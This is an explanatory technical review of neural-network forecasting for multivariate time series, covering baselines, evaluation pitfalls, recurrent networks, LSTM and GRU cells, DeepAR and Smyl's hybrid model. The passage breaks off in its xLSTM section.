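# Neural-network forecasting of multivariate time series: architectures, training failures and evaluation

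## The forecasting task and the simple methods that networks must beat

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, usually at equal intervals, such as a shop's daily sales or the temperature at a weather station every ten minutes. Forecasting means estimating the values that come next. Grid operators forecast demand to decide how much power to generate, and retailers forecast it to decide how much stock to order. A multivariate time series records several variables at the same moments, so past values of one variable may help predict another.

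Statisticians and econometricians built this field (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, 2022), and most of their methods are short formulas with a few coefficients. Neural networks, which came later, are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer tunes on past data. Researchers still dispute whether networks forecast better than the short formulas. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which researchers announce a better network design and new evidence soon undercuts the claim. Because the dispute is about comparisons, the answer depends heavily on how the task is defined and how well the simple methods already perform.

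### Many channels or many series

Each variable in a multivariate time series is called a channel. A forecasting model takes the most recent part of the series, called the lookback window, and predicts values for a number of future steps, called the horizon. The last known time step is the forecast origin. With hourly data, a model with a lookback of 96 and a horizon of 24 uses the past four days to forecast the next day.

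A model may also use covariates, which are extra inputs that it does not have to forecast. Some never change, such as a shop's location. Others are known in advance, such as public holidays, or only up to the forecast origin, such as the number of visitors to the shop. Covariates are included in 46 of the 100 tasks in *fev-bench*, a public test collection for forecasting models (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025).

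Two datasets common in this literature are stored in a similar format but pose quite different forecasting problems. One holds 21 weather variables, recorded every ten minutes at a station in Germany. The other holds the hourly electricity use of 321 customers. Shchur and colleagues describe a dataset as $N$ series with $D$ channels each. The weather data are one series with 21 channels ($N=1$, $D=21$), since temperature, humidity and the other variables are different quantities that describe the same air. The electricity data are more naturally 321 series with one channel each ($N=321$, $D=1$), because every customer's meter measures the same quantity.

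But the 321 meters all report hourly, so it is easy to stack their readings into one table with 321 columns and treat it as a single series with 321 channels. Moretti and colleagues find that recent work often does this, and they blame it for a good deal of confusion. If the columns are similar series, a model can use the same rule for all of them (parameter sharing) and learn it from every customer's data. There is no similar reason to expect a rule for air pressure to work for humidity.

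### From a record to training examples

A network learns from pairs of inputs and correct answers, and a time series supplies these pairs by itself. Take ten hours of two variables, temperature and electricity demand, with a lookback of 4 and a horizon of 2. Sliding a six-hour frame along the record one hour at a time gives five examples:

| Example | Input hours | Target hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 5–6 |
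| 2 | 2–5 | 6–7 |
| 3 | 3–6 | 7–8 |
| 4 | 4–7 | 8–9 |
| 5 | 5–8 | 9–10 |

Each input holds eight numbers (four hours of two variables) and each target holds four. In general, a record of $T$ steps with lookback $W$ and horizon $H$ gives $T-W-H+1$ windows. A year of hourly data with a lookback of 96 and a horizon of 24 gives 8,641 windows. Because they overlap heavily, they carry far less information than 8,641 independent examples would.

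Fitting the network means finding parameters that bring its outputs close to the targets. A loss function measures how far apart they are. A common choice is the mean squared error, which here is the average of the four squared differences between forecast and target. The parameters start out random. The computer calculates the loss on a small batch of windows, along with its gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a slight change in each parameter. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this over many batches is called gradient descent.

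A network can reach a low loss on its training windows by memorising them, so forecasters split the record into consecutive periods. They fit the parameters on the earliest period and use the next, the validation period, to choose settings such as the network's size and when to stop training. They reserve the last, the test period, for measuring the finished model's error. Moretti and colleagues use 70% of each record for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, as earlier work did.

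The order matters because neighbouring windows of a time series are near copies of each other. Examples 1 and 2 in the table share five of their six hours. Shuffling the examples before dividing them, as is usual in machine learning, could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The model would then have been trained on part of the answer, a form of leakage. A test window may still reach back into the validation period for its *input*, since a real forecaster would know those values by then.

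### Recursive and direct forecasts

There are two basic ways to forecast more than one step. A recursive forecast uses a model $g$ that predicts a single step and runs it again and again, feeding each prediction back as input:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = g(y_t, y_{t-1}, \dots), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+2} = g(\hat{y}_{t+1}, y_t, \dots)$$

The hat marks an estimate. One small model then serves any horizon, but from the second step onwards its inputs contain its own mistakes.

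How fast these mistakes grow depends on whether the series returns to an average level. If each value is a fixed multiple of the one before plus unpredictable noise, $y_t = \phi y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, the recursive forecast for step $h$ is $\hat{\phi}^h y_t$. An error of $\delta$ in the estimate of $\phi$ then puts the forecast off by $[(\phi+\delta)^h - \phi^h]\,y_t$. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) warns on this basis that a daily model, which needs 365 steps to cover a year, will diverge exponentially, while a monthly model, which needs 12, will not. This is right for a series that never returns to an average level, but too strong as a general rule. If the true $\phi$ is 1 and the estimate is 1.01, the forecast is 13% too high after 12 steps and nearly 38 times the correct value after 365. With a true $\phi$ of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.95, however, the error rises from 5% of the current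 value at the first step to about 26% around the thirteenth, then shrinks because both the correct forecast and the mistaken one approach zero.

A direct forecast covers all steps of the horizon without feeding any forecasts back in as inputs. The older version fits a separate model for each step, $\hat{y}_{t+h} = g_h(y_t, y_{t-1}, \dots)$. Neural networks usually use one model with $H$ outputs, as do all nine designs in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026). Its errors come from having to learn the link between now and step 24 from pairs of values 24 steps apart, with all the noise of the steps between them, and without using a forecast for step 23. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) points out that separate models use data especially inefficiently, and nothing keeps their forecasts for neighbouring steps consistent.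 A single network with many outputs reduces these problems because the steps share most of its parameters.

The usual textbook rule is that recursive forecasts have high bias and low variance, and direct forecasts the reverse. Bias is error that would remain even with unlimited data, and variance is error from fitting the model on one limited sample. Recursive forecasts can be biased when the function is curved. Suppose the next value is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the value after that is its square. The recursive method predicts the average, 2, for the next value, then squares it to get 4. The correct average is 5, halfway between 1 and 9. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that forecasters often prefer the direct method for nonlinear models because it avoids accumulating errors, but it treats the choice as one to settle by trial on the data at hand.

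Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, show that the rule fails in both directions. Their simplest case is a linear model with two lags, $\hat{y}_{t+1} = b_1 y_t + b_2 y_{t-1}$. Running it twice gives

$$\hat{y}_{t+2} = (b_1^2 + b_2)\,y_t + b_1 b_2\,y_{t-1}$$

which is again a linear model with two lags. They prove that a suitable $b_1$ and $b_2$ can reproduce *any* direct two-step model of that form, so recursion loses nothing in what it can express. (Training on one-step errors need not find the right pair if the model is wrong about the series, so this does not clear recursion of bias in practice.) With nonlinear models, running the function twice produces new terms that a direct model of the same size lacks, and this can help or hurt.

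They also compared recursive and direct forecasts on real data, the temperature of an electricity transformer at 15-minute intervals. They ran a tiny network 50 times in each mode from different random starting points, and the recursive version had a lower average error but a larger spread. The network had only two hidden units and forecast only two steps, so this is weak evidence about a horizon of 96. In their simulations, which are a more useful guide, recursive forecasts did better when the randomness was in the process itself, and direct forecasts did better when the measurements were noisy.

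### The simple methods

A baseline is a simple method used as a comparison for a more complex one. The simplest in common use is the **naive forecast**, which repeats the last known value at every step: $\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t$. It captures only the current level of a series. On a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus pure noise, no method can do better except by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues count stock prices and wind speed among the series that come close to a random walk. The naive forecast works poorly on hourly electricity demand, because a forecast made at the six o'clock peak predicts peak demand all night.

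The **seasonal naive forecast** repeats the value from one season earlier: $\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_{t+h-m}$, where $m$ is the number of time steps in a season (24 for hourly data with a daily cycle). If the horizon is longer than a season, it repeats the last observed season again. It reproduces the shape of the cycle but ignores any trend and anything that has happened since the last season, such as a cold front that arrived this morning. It also follows only one cycle. For a series with both weekly and yearly cycles, *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, advises using the stronger one.

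**Exponential smoothing** is a compromise between the naive forecast, which jumps with each new value, and the average of the whole record, which hardly moves. It keeps a running level, $\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$, and forecasts that level. MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* gives the weight of an observation $j$ steps back as $\alpha(1-\alpha)^j$, so with $\alpha = 0.3$ the latest values have weights of 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on. At $\alpha = 1$ it becomes the naive forecast. The basic version forecasts a flat line, while extended versions add similar equations for a trend and a season. None of them captures a pattern such as a dip in sales two days after every spike.

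**ARIMA** can pick that up. The name stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. The method first replaces the series by its changes from step to step, $y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$ (once, more than once or not at all), and then predicts the next change from past changes and past forecast errors:

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q} + \varepsilon_t$$

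*ARIMA models*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, calls ARIMA and exponential smoothing the two most widely used approaches. Exponential smoothing describes trend and season, while ARIMA describes how each value depends on earlier ones. ARIMA takes the changes between successive values to remove a drifting level, which would mislead the regression. For a seasonal cycle, it also takes the change from one season to the next. The dependence on earlier values is always linear, and this form of the model uses only one channel.

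**Vector autoregression** extends the idea to several channels. Each channel gets its own equation, with past values of all channels on the right-hand side. For two channels and one lag, the first equation is $y_{1,t} = c_1 + \phi_{11} y_{1,t-1} + \phi_{12} y_{2,t-1} + \varepsilon_{1,t}$, and $\phi_{12}$ measures how much the second channel helps to predict the first. Forecasts beyond one step are recursive. A model with $K$ channels and $p$ lags has $K + pK^2$ coefficients, which becomes a problem as $K$ grows. OTexts' *Vector autoregressions* gives the example of five channels and three lags, which need 80 coefficients. With three lags, the 21 weather variables would need 1,344 and the 321 customers would need 309,444. Each coefficient adds estimation error to the forecast, so in practice people keep $K$ small or force most coefficients towards zero.

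**Linear regression on lags** uses the lookback window as a list of inputs and fits one equation for each future step:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = c_h + w_{h,1}\,y_t + w_{h,2}\,y_{t-1} + \dots + w_{h,W}\,y_{t-W+1}$$

This is a direct forecast. The regression is harder to beat than it looks, because a weight of 1 on the last value and 0 elsewhere gives the naive forecast, and a weight of 1 on the value a day earlier gives the seasonal naive. It can also learn any mixture of the two that fits the training data. However, it cannot represent an effect that changes with circumstances. For example, a warmer hour lowers electricity demand in January but raises it in July.

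**Gradient-boosted trees** handle such cases. A decision tree sorts examples by yes-or-no questions ("was demand 24 hours ago above 500?", "is it a Sunday?") and returns a constant for each group. Boosting adds up many small trees, $\hat{y} = \sum_k \eta f_k(x)$, where each new tree $f_k$ corrects the errors left by the earlier ones and $\eta$ keeps each correction small. The inputs $x$ are lagged values, recent averages and covariates. Because the trees return constants fitted to past data, they can hardly forecast a value higher than any they trained on. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate this with a steadily rising series, where machine-learning models using the raw past values could barely forecast beyond their training range. Forecasting the change instead of the level, as ARIMA does, largely fixes this problem.

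### Why a small error proves little

Suppose that a share index stands near 6,000 and typically moves 50 points in a day. A forecast that tomorrow's close will equal today's will typically be off by 50 points, or under 1%. A network with a typical error of 55 points would also look excellent, but it would be less accurate than that simple forecast. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), a study of the S&P 500 share index, argues that an error in index points shows nothing about what a network has learned unless it is compared with the error of repeating the last value on the same test days.

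Plots can also make a naive forecast look more accurate than it is. When the forecaster updates a one-step naive forecast every day, its curve is the true curve shifted one day to the right, so it seems to follow every turn. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, but the error is the vertical gap, which can be large on the days that matter.

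The same thing happened with a standard research dataset, the daily exchange rates of eight countries. Zeng and colleagues showed that repeating the last value matched or beat the best published results on it. For this reason, *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced the PatchTST network, kept the dataset separate from its eight main ones.

The baseline also has to suit the series. Hourly electricity demand has a daily cycle, so any model that captures the cycle will beat the plain naive forecast. A network should instead be compared with the seasonal naive forecast or, better, with a regression whose lookback covers a full day. Hewamalage and colleagues say they regularly come across papers at leading machine-learning venues, some with best-paper awards, that test long forecasts of seasonal series against methods that ignore seasonality. *Low-hanging fruit* also points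 to failures in business, citing an analysis by Morlidge in which half of the forecasts from several businesses were no better than the naive one.

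## How LSTMs and other recurrent networks forecast

A regression on lags takes in the whole lookback window at once, with a separate weight for each position. A recurrent neural network instead takes in one time step at a time and keeps a running summary of the past. The summary is a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$. In the plain version, which Jeffrey Elman published in 1990, each new state depends on the previous state and the newest inputs:

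$$h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + V x_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ holds the channels and covariates at step $t$, $U$ and $V$ are matrices of weights, and $b$ is a list of constants. The function tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The network uses the same $U$, $V$ and $b$ at every step, so a longer lookback needs no extra parameters. A final linear layer turns the last hidden state into a forecast. Exponential smoothing is similar in that its level also mixes the previous level with the newest value, but the network keeps dozens of numbers like this level and learns the mixing rule from data.

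### Why gradients vanish or explode

To find the gradient, the computer treats the network as a chain of identical copies, one for each time step, and works backwards from the error through the chain. This is backpropagation through time. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the gradient of the error $E_t$ at step $t$ as a sum of contributions from all steps up to $t$:

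$$\frac{\partial E_t}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k \le t} \frac{\partial E_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial^+ h_k}{\partial \theta}$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and the last factor is their immediate effect on the state at step $k$. The trouble comes from the middle factor, which measures how strongly the state at step $k$ still affects the state at step $t$. It is a product with one term for every step in between:

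$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = \prod_{i=k+1}^{t} \mathrm{diag}(1-h_i^2)\,U$$

The expression $1-h_i^2$ is the slope of tanh. With a single hidden unit, each term is a single number. If that number is 0.9 at every step, the product is 0.08 after 24 steps and about 0.00000002 after 168, which is a week of hourly data. If it is 1.1, the product is about 10 after 24 steps and 9 million after 168.

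With many units, the outcome depends on how much $U$ can stretch a vector. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if $U$ shrinks every vector, the product must vanish. The slope of the sigmoid, another common squashing function, never exceeds 1/4, so the gradient vanishes if $U$ stretches every vector less than fourfold. (Pascanu and colleagues state the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of $U$, but their proof relies on the largest stretch, which can be greater.) If $U$ stretches some vectors beyond these limits, the gradient can explode but won't always, because the slope falls towards zero when a unit is close to its maximum or minimum.

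When gradients vanish, a recurrent network can still learn from recent steps, because their contributions to the gradient survive. A network forecasting hourly demand would keep adjusting to the last few hours but learn almost nothing from the same hour last week. This problem is hard to detect. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) points out that an exploding gradient can be recognized by its size, but a gradient near zero may simply mean that the distant value has no effect on the outcome.

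An experiment by Pascanu and colleagues shows that training can fail to teach a plain recurrent network a long-term dependency that the network is able to represent. The input was a long stream of symbols with an A or a B at the beginning and another in the middle, and the network had to output their order at the end. Ordinary gradient descent failed once the stream was longer than 20 steps. With a cap on the gradient's size and a penalty that discouraged it from shrinking or growing on its way back through the steps, the network succeeded every time on streams of up to 200 steps.

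### Inside the LSTM cell

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, tackles the problem by changing the cell. It adds a second list of numbers, the cell state $c_t$, which changes mainly by addition. Three gates, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1, control what enters, stays in and leaves it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
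i_t &= \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(U_c h_{t-1} + V_c x_t + b_c) && \text{candidate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The sigmoid is $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state remains, and the input gate sets how much of the proposed new content, called the candidate, is added. The output gate controls how much of the cell state reaches the hidden state, which is used to compute the forecast and the next step's gates.

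Take a cell with one input and one hidden unit. Let the new input be $x_t = 1$, the previous hidden state 0.2 and the previous cell state 0.6. With some made-up weights, one step looks like this:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | σ(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 + 1) = σ(1.6) | 0.832 |
| Input gate | σ(−0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 + 0) = σ(0.9) | 0.711 |
| Output gate | σ(1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0) = σ(0.7) | 0.668 |
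| Candidate | tanh(1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0) = tanh(1.0) | 0.762 |
| Cell state | 0.832 × 0.6 + 0.711 × 0.762 | 1.041 |
| Hidden state | 0.668 × tanh(1.041) | 0.520 |

The cell has kept 83% of its old content and added 71% of the candidate.

Along the direct path from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$, the gradient is multiplied only by $f_t$. The 1997 version had no forget gate, so this factor was exactly 1 and the gradient passed through any number of steps unchanged. Felix Gers and colleagues added the gate in 2000 so that the cell could clear itself. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 18% of the gradient is left after 168 steps. With 0.9, it vanishes as it does in the plain network. The LSTM therefore has a long memory only if training pushes some forget gates close to 1. To make this easier, *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) initializes the constant $b_f$ to 1, so the gates begin near 0.73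 instead of 0.5.

The LSTM's design does not explicitly deal with exploding gradients, as Pascanu and colleagues note. The cell state also affects its own future through the hidden state and the gates. That route passes through the $U$ matrices, and repeated multiplication by them can still make the gradient grow. The common claim that the LSTM cures both vanishing and exploding gradients, which Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019) make in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, is therefore too strong.

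### Counting parameters, and the GRU

Consider an LSTM with 7 inputs and 64 hidden units. Each gate, and likewise the candidate, needs a weight from each of the 7 inputs and 64 previous hidden values to each of the 64 units, plus 64 constants. The total is

$$4 \times (64 \times 71 + 64) = 18{,}432$$

The PyTorch library reports 18,688 parameters because it stores two lists of constants, although one is enough. Most of these parameters connect the hidden units to each other, and each extra input channel adds only 256. With all 321 electricity customers as inputs, the cell would have 98,816 parameters, and a layer forecasting one step for every customer would add 20,865. The vector autoregression with three lags had 309,444.

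The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, drops the separate cell state and makes do with two gates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_t &= \sigma(U_u h_{t-1} + V_u x_t + b_u) && \text{update gate}\\
r_t &= \sigma(U_r h_{t-1} + V_r x_t + b_r) && \text{reset gate}\\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + V_h x_t + b_h) && \text{candidate}\\
h_t &= (1-u_t) \odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde{h}_t && \text{hidden state}
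\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is the formula for exponential smoothing, except that the smoothing weight $u_t$ varies with the data at each step. The update gate replaces both the input and forget gates of the LSTM, so the GRU cannot keep all of its old content and add new content in full at the same step. The reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. The GRU has three blocks of weights instead of the LSTM's four, which gives 13,824 parameters in the same example.

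There is little evidence that the choice between an LSTM and a GRU matters much for forecasting. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a 2017 comparison by Bianchi and colleagues, in which the two did about equally well on synthetic series and real electricity load. The plain recurrent network did almost as well and trained faster. Bianchi and colleagues suggested that gates may help more in language, where dependencies can be abrupt and highly nonlinear.

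### Training on long records

Backpropagation through time has to store the states of every step it will go back through, which for a year of hourly data means 8,760 steps before a single parameter update. Networks are therefore usually trained with truncated backpropagation, which processes, say, 168 steps (one week), goes back through only those, updates the parameters and moves on to the next 168. It can pass the final state to the next stretch as a constant, but no gradient flows back through it. The network may still carry information for longer than a week, but no gradient trains it to store information that becomes useful ten days later.

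Gradient clipping handles exploding gradients by shrinking any gradient $g$ longer than a threshold $\tau$ to $\tau g / \lVert g \rVert$, which leaves its direction unchanged. A network with one unit, no inputs and no tanh shows why this helps. Its state is $h_t = u^t h_0$, so with $h_0 = 1$, the slope of $h_{50}$ with respect to $u$ is about 0.3 at $u = 0.9$ and about 5,300 at $u = 1.1$. The error surface is nearly flat and then rises steeply. Without clipping, one step taken on the steep part can move the parameters far from the region where training was making progress.

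Pascanu and colleagues suggest choosing the clipping threshold from the average length of the gradient over many updates, and found that the exact value mattered little. On the Nottingham music dataset, clipping reduced the training loss from 3.67 to 3.21 and the test loss from 3.80 to 3.48. Because the training loss also fell, they concluded that clipping works by helping optimisation rather than by preventing overfitting.

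Most forecasting code resets the hidden state to zero at the start of each window, as DeepAR does. This is the only sensible choice with the overlapping windows of the previous section, because a window covering hours 1–96 ends with the state at hour 96, while the next window starts at hour 2. Shuffling the training windows, which is harmless once the periods are separate, also breaks any link between one window and the next.

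An LSTM whose state is reset to zero before each input window cannot use anything from before that window, however well its cell retains information. With a lookback of 96 hours, for example, it cannot use demand from a week earlier. To avoid this limit, a forecaster can process each series in order and carry the state forward. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models*, distinguish memory that a model resets for each sequence from memory that continues to evolve while the model is in use. A forecaster should handle the state the same way in training and in use, because a network trained only from empty states may behave unpredictably with a state built up over a year. Several series can share one network's weights, but each needs its own state.

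### From one state to many steps ahead

After the last step of the lookback, the network holds a summary of the past, which can be turned into a forecast for, say, 24 hours in several ways. A recursive network feeds each forecast back in as input for the next step. If it has seven input channels, it must forecast all seven, even if only electricity demand is of interest, unless the others are known in advance.

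An encoder-decoder network uses two recurrent networks. The encoder processes the lookback and passes its final state to the decoder, which produces the forecast step by step. At each step, the decoder takes in the previous value and any covariates known for that hour, such as a holiday. Researchers developed this design for machine translation, where input and output differ in length and kind. Its weakness is that the encoder's final state must hold everything the decoder gets from the lookback. In an LSTM with 64 units, that state consists of 64 hidden and 64 cell values.

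A direct output layer is simpler. It multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to give all 24 values at once, which takes $24 \times 65 = 1{,}560$ parameters for one channel. Hewamalage and colleagues used such a layer in most of their designs. They sometimes computed a loss at every step of the series, so the state at each step had to forecast the values that followed. One pass over a long series then provides many training forecasts instead of one. Ruofeng Wen and colleagues (2017) kept a recurrent encoder but replaced the decoder with feed-forward networks, which can still use future covariates for each hour.

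Recursive networks and decoders usually train by **teacher forcing**, in which the network receives the actual previous value at each step instead of its own forecast. This keeps the inputs realistic even early in training, when the network's forecasts are poor. According to Pascanu and colleagues, teacher forcing can also make exploding gradients less likely.

Training on actual previous values creates a mismatch with how the network is later used. Hourly demand is usually close to demand in the previous hour, so the network learns to rely heavily on that value. When it forecasts 24 hours ahead, only the first step uses a real measurement for the previous hour. The other 23 use the network's own forecasts, which contain errors that were absent from its training inputs. Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, is one remedy. It randomly replaces some of the actual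 values with the network's own predictions during training.

It is unclear how much the mismatch matters in forecasting. It causes serious problems in language tasks, but Salinas and colleagues saw no harm from it in DeepAR. In preliminary trials, for which they published no figures, versions of scheduled sampling slowed training and did not significantly improve accuracy. Even if the mismatch is harmless in forecasting, a recursive forecast carries its own errors forward, however the network was trained.

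### DeepAR: sampling possible futures

Salinas and colleagues built DeepAR at Amazon, where a retailer needs forecasts for hundreds of thousands of products and wants to know how high demand might go as well as its most likely value. DeepAR is a recursive LSTM that forecasts a probability distribution at each step. It works as follows:

1. For each series, DeepAR calculates a scale $\nu$, which is 1 plus the average value over the lookback, and divides the past values by it. A product that sells three units a week and one that sells three thousand then look similar to the network.
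2. Starting from a zero state, the LSTM goes through the lookback. At each step it takes in the previous value and covariates such as the hour, the day of the week, the product category and the age of the series.
3. An output layer turns each hidden state into the parameters of a distribution for the next value. For continuous data this is a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation. For sales counts it is a negative binomial, with a mean $\mu$ and a shape parameter $\kappa$ that together give a variance of $\mu + \kappa\mu^2$.
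4. In training, the computer adjusts the parameters to raise the log-probability of the values that actually occurred, with teacher forcing throughout.
5. To forecast, DeepAR draws a random value from the first future distribution, feeds it back as input, draws the next value, and so on to the end of the horizon. This gives one possible future. Salinas and colleagues drew 200 of them for each forecast.

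Suppose a product sells 9 units a week on average, so $\nu = 10$, and the output layer produces the raw numbers 0.5 and −1. DeepAR passes both through the function $\log(1+e^a)$ to make them positive. It then multiplies the first by $\nu$, which gives a mean of 9.7, and divides the second by $\sqrt{\nu}$, which gives a $\kappa$ of about 0.1. The standard deviation is 4.4 units, compared with 3.1 if purchases came independently at a steady rate. The extra parameter $\kappa$ thus allows for the bursts that are typical of sales.

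The sampled futures are useful when a decision depends on several steps together. A shop that reorders every nine weeks needs the distribution of the nine-week total, which it can get by adding up each path. Separate distributions for each week are not enough, because they do not show whether good weeks tend to follow good weeks. Salinas and colleagues tested this by shuffling the sampled values among the paths at each step, which kept each week's distribution but removed the links between weeks. The forecasts for longer spans became less reliable, and the error of the 90% quantile rose by 10%. Sampling is less suited to estimating extreme quantiles, since with 200 paths an estimate of the 99th percentile depends on only about two of them.

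In retail data, a few products account for a large share of sales, so DeepAR picks training windows with a probability proportional to their scale. Otherwise it would rarely train on the products that matter most. Windows may also begin before a product existed, with zeros for the missing past, which teaches the network how new products behave. When an item is out of stock, zero sales do not mean zero demand, so Salinas and colleagues propose filling those weeks with samples from the model and leaving them out of the loss.

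For the electricity data, DeepAR used three LSTM layers of 40 units each, with a lookback of 168 hours and a horizon of 24. It applies the same weights to all customers but forecasts each customer's consumption from that customer's own past and the covariates, so it is a global, channel-independent model. The DeepAR paper reported errors around 15% lower than those of earlier methods.

### Smyl's hybrid: smoothing inside the network

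DeepAR divides each series by a single average, and its network learns the seasonal pattern. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won the M4 forecasting competition in 2018 with a model that estimates the seasonal pattern separately. The M4 series came from many sources and had no dates attached, so a network had no input showing which month was December. In Smyl (2020), *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, exponential smoothing estimates the level and season of each series, and an LSTM shared by many series forecasts the rest.

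The smoothing part keeps a level $\ell_t$ and a seasonal factor $s_t$ for each series:

$$\ell_t = \alpha \frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+m} = \beta \frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t$$

Here $m$ is the length of the season. The first formula updates the level with the newest value after removing its seasonal effect, and the second updates the seasonal factor for the same month next year. Each monthly series has its own two smoothing weights and twelve starting factors, for a total of 14 parameters.

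To prepare the LSTM's input, the model then divides the values in the input window by the latest level and by their seasonal factors and takes logarithms, so that all series are near zero whatever their size. Scaling each series to the range from 0 to 1, a common alternative, would discard the strength of the trend. As Smyl notes, a series that grows from 100 to 110 would look much like one that grows from 100 to 200.

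The LSTM produces one number for each future step, and the model reverses the preparation:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = e^{\mathrm{NN}_h(x)} \cdot \ell_t \cdot s_{t+h}$$

Suppose the latest level is 200, December's factor is 1.3 and the LSTM's output for December is 0.05. The forecast is $e^{0.05} \times 200 \times 1.3 \approx 273$. An output of zero would give 260, the forecast from exponential smoothing without a trend. The LSTM therefore only has to learn how series depart from that forecast.

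Gradient descent fits the smoothing weights of each series together with the shared weights of the LSTM. This is the main difference from removing the season beforehand, which is done without regard to whether it helps the forecast. Removal beforehand also tends to be least accurate at the end of the series, where accuracy matters most. With joint fitting, the prepared inputs change after every pass through the data because the smoothing weights have changed.

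The LSTM layers are *dilated*, meaning a layer takes its hidden state from several steps back instead of from the previous step. For monthly series, Smyl used four layers that reach back 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Information from a year ago then arrives in one step instead of twelve. Ordinary LSTM layers did slightly worse, and Smyl expected networks without recurrence to do worse still.

Other ingredients had little to do with recurrence. A penalty on abrupt changes in the growth of the level made the seasonal factors capture the seasonal pattern, and Smyl thinks the model might not have won without it. The final forecasts averaged six to nine training runs with different random starts, and the last few passes of each run. So the M4 victory does not show that an LSTM alone would have done as well. The model was also weaker on daily and weekly series. Smyl later traced part of the problem to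 smoothing weights that were still changing when training ended, and giving them three times the learning rate clearly improved the results.

*Fast ES-RNN* (2019) moved ES-RNN from C++ to PyTorch to speed up training, and *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model* (2020) adapted the model to forecast electricity load.

### What recurrence costs

A recurrent network cannot calculate the hidden state $h_t$ before it has $h_{t-1}$. Graphics processors are fast because they carry out thousands of calculations at once, but a lookback of 720 steps requires 720 sequential calculations, and training requires another 720 for backpropagation. Processing many series in parallel uses more of the hardware but doesn't reduce the number of sequential calculations.

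The other drawback is fading memory. The state has a fixed size, so each new step has to share space with everything before it. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of winter peak demand, which may depend on what happened the previous winter. In hourly data that is more than 8,000 steps back, and the state may have discarded the information long before it is needed. Hewamalage and colleagues also found in the literature that recurrent networks do not retain a whole series in practice, even though in theory they could.

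Several designs therefore give the network a shorter path to earlier inputs. At each step, Hewamalage and colleagues feed the cell a window of recent values slightly longer than either the seasonal cycle or the forecast horizon. For daily data with a weekly cycle and a 56-day horizon, the window holds 9 or 70 values, depending on which is used. Smyl uses a similar window along with dilated layers. Attention goes further by letting the network average earlier states, with weights that depend on the current step, but the network must then store those states.

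The state's fixed size is also an advantage when new measurements arrive. The network needs only one state update per measurement before it can forecast, and the time and memory this takes do not grow with the length of the record.

### The xLSTM

Hochreiter's group returned to the LSTM in 2024 to try to compete with Transformers, the networks behind large language models. In *xLSTM*, Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) write that the original LSTM struggles to revise what it has stored, stores too little, and has to process a sequence in order. They propose two new cells, each of which fixes only some of these weaknesses.

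The **sLSTM** addresses revision. Its input gate is an exponential, $i_t = e^{a}$, so it can take any positive value instead of stopping at 1. The forget gate can be an exponential or a sigmoid. To keep the result in a reasonable range, the cell adds up the gate values in a normaliser $n_t$ and divides by it:

$$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde{c}_t, \qquad n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \frac{c_t}{n_t}$$

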